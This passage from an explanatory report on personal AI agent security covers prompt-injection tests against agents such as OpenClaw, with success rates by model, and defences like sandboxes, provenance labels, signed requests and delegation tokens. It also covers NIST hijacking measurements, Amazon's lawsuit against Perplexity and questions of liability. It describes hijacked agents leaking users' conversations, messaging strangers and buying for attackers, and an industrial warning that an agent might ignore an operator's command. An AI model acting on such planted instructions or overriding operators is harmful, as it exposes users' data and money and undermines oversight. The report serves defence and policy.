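| Nanobot | Small core program, sandbox switched on | 7 of 15 | 0 of 5 |

NemoClaw's sandbox stopped attackers from rewriting the agent's program, stealing credentials from the computer or fetching arbitrary web pages. But attackers could still read another user's conversations and make the agent message people who had not contacted it. Both attacks succeeded against all four agents tested, none of which had any protection against them. The researchers attribute the leaked conversations to a lack of isolation between different users' sessions.

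The figures probably overstate the danger to someone who doesn't share their agent. In 11 of the attacks, the attacker was someone whose messages the agent already accepted, and in several attacks one user tried to reach another's data. The other five started with a malicious skill, which is a realistic threat to any OpenClaw owner.

The choice of model also mattered more than the overall result suggests. The main tests used Qwen 3.5, a freely available model. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the OpenClaw attacks with GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 succeeded. To save money, they did not reword the attacks that failed, so a determined attacker might do better. On IronClaw, six of the seven attacks still worked with GPT-5.5. The researchers conclude that agents cannot rely on the model to refuse. That seems right, although GPT-5.5 did protect OpenClaw from most of the attacks as originally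 worded. They tested a version of OpenClaw from April 2026, and version 2.0 may behave differently.

Their recommendations overlap with CaMeL. Each tool should receive only the text it needs, not the whole message list, and text should carry a record of where it came from. Each skill should have to declare its permissions, as a phone app does, so that a weather skill cannot read email. The runtime should enforce these rules and keep logs that neither the model nor a skill can alter.

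### Which designs have reached products

Sandboxes are the most widely deployed of these defenses. Claude Code, Cowork and claude.ai all use them, and OpenClaw owners can install Nvidia's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside one. Cowork and ChatGPT also offer separate browsers to ordinary users.

The Rule of Two is advice, so it applies only if a product's developer or owner sets the product up to follow it. Anthropic gives Cowork users a simpler version, in which a successful attack requires Claude both to read material from sources the user doesn't trust and to be able to do something harmful. Users can remove either condition, but a mail assistant normally meets both. Users can now set particular tools, such as one that sends email, to "Always ask". Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* says this setting applies even in the mode that skips other approvals, but warns that Claude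 may reach the same information through a different tool without asking.

None of the main consumer agents seems to use labels that follow each piece of data, as CaMeL does. Some products use a related technique, in which a helper agent reads untrusted pages and returns only structured facts to the main agent. Anthropic warns that this can backfire if the main agent trusts the helper's answer more than it would have trusted the page.

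Such labels are especially hard to apply to browser agents and computer use. CaMeL's interpreter can check a call to a tool that sends text to an address, because the call contains both the text and the address. An agent that works from screenshots clicks at a point on the screen and presses keys, so the software would first have to work out which site will receive the text.

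## What websites, standards bodies and authorities have done

A website usually can't tell a customer from the customer's agent, so it can't give the agent fewer rights. A shop that wanted to let agents browse but not buy would first have to identify which signed-in accounts were being used by agents.

Sites can look for signs of automation, but a developer can change the software to hide them. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it blocked Perplexity's Comet agent from customer accounts on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version designed to evade the block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the agent identified itself.

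### Signed requests

Browsers send each site a short description of themselves, called a user-agent string. An agent could identify itself there, but the string is plain text that any program can copy or leave out. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Web Bot Auth that works on signatures for automated visitors.

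1. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key at a known web address and keeps the matching private key secret.
2. The agent's software signs part of each request with the private key, including the site's address and an expiry time.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. A copied signature fails at any other site, and stops working when it expires.

The signature format has been a published standard since 2024, and the group began drafting the rules for bots and agents in 2025. OpenAI signs requests from the ChatGPT agent that runs on OpenAI's computers. Cloudflare, which protects many websites from unwanted traffic, checks such signatures for its customers. Visa's scheme for shopping agents uses the same format.

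A valid signature shows which company's agent sent a request, but not whether the user wanted it, and a hijacked agent's requests would be signed too. A site could still use the signature, for example to ask for a passkey whenever an agent enters a new delivery address. Signing is harder to apply to an agent in the user's own browser, because anyone who controls the computer may be able to copy the private key.

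Developers also have a reason not to sign, since a site that can recognise an agent can block it. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use even a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block its agent.

### Tokens that name the user and the agent

OAuth, the standard behind most consent pages and access tokens, has had an extension since 2020 that lets a token identify both the user and the software acting for them. In the hotel example, the token could identify the guest as the customer and the agent as the actor, and allow only a date change on one booking. The hotel could then refuse the agent's request to change the recovery email address but accept the same request from the guest. It could also record which of them had acted.

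Companies can already use these tokens between their own systems, but no large shop or hotel chain seems to accept them from personal agents. A shop or hotel would have to define the permissions and build the checks, and it would gain little until many customers have agents that can use the tokens.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, announced in April 2026 that it plans to develop standards for how users delegate authority to agents and for payments that agents make. Google and Mastercard contributed designs in which the user signs a record of what the agent may buy, so the shop and the bank can check the purchase against it.

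If the user has to sign a record of what the agent may buy with a passkey, a hidden instruction in an email can't produce the signature. But the record protects the user only if it is specific. A record that said "one tablet, under $300, to my home address" would have stopped Zenity's order to the attacker's address, while "whatever I need this week" might not have. FIDO does not seem to have published a finished standard for agents yet.

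### What NIST has measured and what it plans

NIST's clearest findings are about agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. In January 2025 it reported testing an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated accounts. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one, which specialists wrote for that agent, succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating attacks up to 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The model is long out of date, but the gap between 11% and 81% supports the earlier warning about tests that use only known attacks.

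NIST's March 2026 analysis covers newer models. It draws on a public competition run by Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Participants succeeded at least once against every model, but with that many attempts, this is weak evidence of how often a single email would work.

Work on identity and authorisation is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper proposing a project to demonstrate how organisations could identify agents, limit their authority and record what they do, with comments due by April 2. The paper poses questions and lists existing standards that might help, such as OAuth, but reports no tests of whether they work for agents. It mainly covers agents inside organisations, where one employer controls both the agent and the systems it enters. A person's agent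 using a hotel website is a harder case because no single party controls both. Private companies also do not have to follow NIST's standards.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

These methods need the website and the agent's developer to cooperate. Amazon and Perplexity did not cooperate, and according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, their dispute was the first in which a US federal appeals court considered whether an agent acting for a user may enter a site that forbids it.

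Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Amazon's lawyer repeated this on October 31, 2025, in a formal letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), and accused Perplexity of "persistently" refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

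Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on March 9, 2026, Amazon won a court order requiring Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that the agent entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. She relied on a 2016 case that Facebook won against a company that kept using the site with users' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. The appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

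### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, overturned the order on August 4. Judge Smith wrote for a three-judge panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers at all.

Based on how Comet works, the court concluded that the user is the one who enters Amazon's site when the agent acts there. The browser runs on the user's computer, and only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step but never connect to Amazon. The hacking law punishes "whoever" enters a computer without permission, which means a person or a company, and the court treated the agent as a tool, however advanced.

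Amazon had argued that this ignores who makes the decisions. A browser like Safari can fill in an address, but Comet's agent chooses what to click, following instructions from Perplexity. The court accepted that the agent does more than passively collect data. It left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gains entry. It preferred the narrower reading partly because the law is a criminal one, and if Perplexity were trespassing, customers who asked its agent to shop might be guilty of helping it.

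The court found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon, so it did not need to decide whether a customer's permission overrides a shop's ban. Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the agent's actions under other laws.

Security played only a small part in the case. Amazon said the agent exposed its customers to attack, but Perplexity pointed out that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the risks. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. The court found this evidence weak. Zenity's purchase on Amazon, described earlier, used Atlas, not Comet.

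Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies to avoid direct connections between their servers and the sites their agents visit. This is sensible legal advice, but it could make users less safe because it favours agents that work in the user's own browser, where they can reach every account the user is logged in to, over cloud browsers that hold only the logins a task needs. ChatGPT's cloud browser connects to websites from OpenAI's computers, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling may not protect it.

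### The dispute at the end of 2026

Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider and lost again on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the court and relied more on contract law.

At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the activities of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1, the judge had dismissed parts of the amended suit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The appeals court considered only the browser on the user's computer, so an assistant that works differently could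 lead to a different result. No court has issued a final judgment on any of the claims.

On September 20, Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's assistant Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. In a pop-up, Amazon told customers who sent Muse to shop that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" broke conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Both claims about passwords could be true, since a credential broker can store passwords and enter them for an agent without revealing them to it.

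Using an agent on Amazon is probably not hacking, at least with a browser like Comet, but it can break the customer's contract with Amazon.

### Official warnings about OpenClaw

Authorities have mostly given advice about agents such as OpenClaw. On February 12, 2026, the Dutch data protection authority warned that these agents carry major security risks and advised against using them on systems that hold sensitive data. The warning does not ban the software, but a company whose agent leaks customer records can already be fined under European data protection law.

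On March 10, China's national cyber emergency centre called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" (China Daily, 2026). Twelve days later, the centre and an industry association issued recommendations for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*).

Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people, that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Several had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it. Some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the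 report, according to Parashuraman (2026) in *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*.

Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* calls China's restrictions on OpenClaw a ban, which is fair for the employees who were ordered not to use it but not for the public. The same week, China's central bank issued a separate warning about AI in finance.

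A notice for Chinese industrial firms, carried by the news site Huanqiu, recommends that, in principle, firms not give OpenClaw system-level permissions, because the agent might ignore an operator's legitimate command and stop a production line or damage equipment. It also warns that an attacker could try more than 80 published vulnerabilities against a control panel left open to the internet.

Singapore chose to explain how to use OpenClaw more safely. In May, IMDA, the government's media and technology regulator, applied the country's voluntary framework for governing agents to OpenClaw in its *Case Study* (2026). Two weeks later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore pointed readers to the case study in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) and acknowledged that such agents bring "real productivity benefits" along with serious risks. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner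 has also issued a statement, which CUHK's *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks* passed on to the university's staff and students. It warns that agents may ask for extensive permissions on the user's system.

### Who pays when an agent causes a loss

Banking rules distinguish payments the customer authorised from those they did not. Lawmakers wrote these rules with human customers and thieves in mind, and no court seems to have applied them to a personal agent hijacked by a stranger. How they would probably apply depends on what went wrong.

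If the agent buys the wrong thing, the user will probably have to pay, because they gave it authority to shop and the bank can treat the payment as authorised. Their best remedy is usually the shop's returns policy. Consumers in the European Union can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but that right does not cover a hotel room booked for particular dates, so a mistaken booking may cost the user more than a purchase they can return.

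A purchase that follows a hidden instruction is harder to classify. Under US rules for bank accounts, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit. The customer could argue that a stranger's email started the payment, and the bank could reply that the customer's own software sent it, using access the customer had provided. For credit cards, federal law limits the customer's loss from unauthorised use to $50. But the bank may argue that the agent had "apparent authority", meaning that the shop had good reason to think the customer had agreed. A shop that received a valid session and the saved card might well have thought so.

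The user's position is stronger if the agent gives a code to an attacker who then makes the transfer. Under the official US commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if someone else started it after obtaining the means of access by fraud. The rules do not cover whether deceiving the user's agent counts as deceiving the user, although it would be odd to protect people who read out a code themselves but not those whose software did. A user who does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank statement can be liable for all the transfers that follow.

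In the European Union and Britain, banks must normally refund unauthorised payments unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank might consider a customer grossly negligent for giving an agent both a banking password and access to the mailbox that receives sign-in codes, particularly if the agent's developer had advised against using it for banking, as Anthropic does.

Terms of service, like Anthropic's for Claude in Chrome, put most of the remaining risk on the user. Amazon's terms let it treat a customer's use of an unapproved agent as a breach. Such terms bind the user and the company, but they don't remove a customer's rights against a bank under payment law. Users could also try to recover a loss from the agent's developer by arguing that it was negligent. They would have to prove that better safeguards would have prevented the loss, and the evidence would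 often be in the developer's logs.
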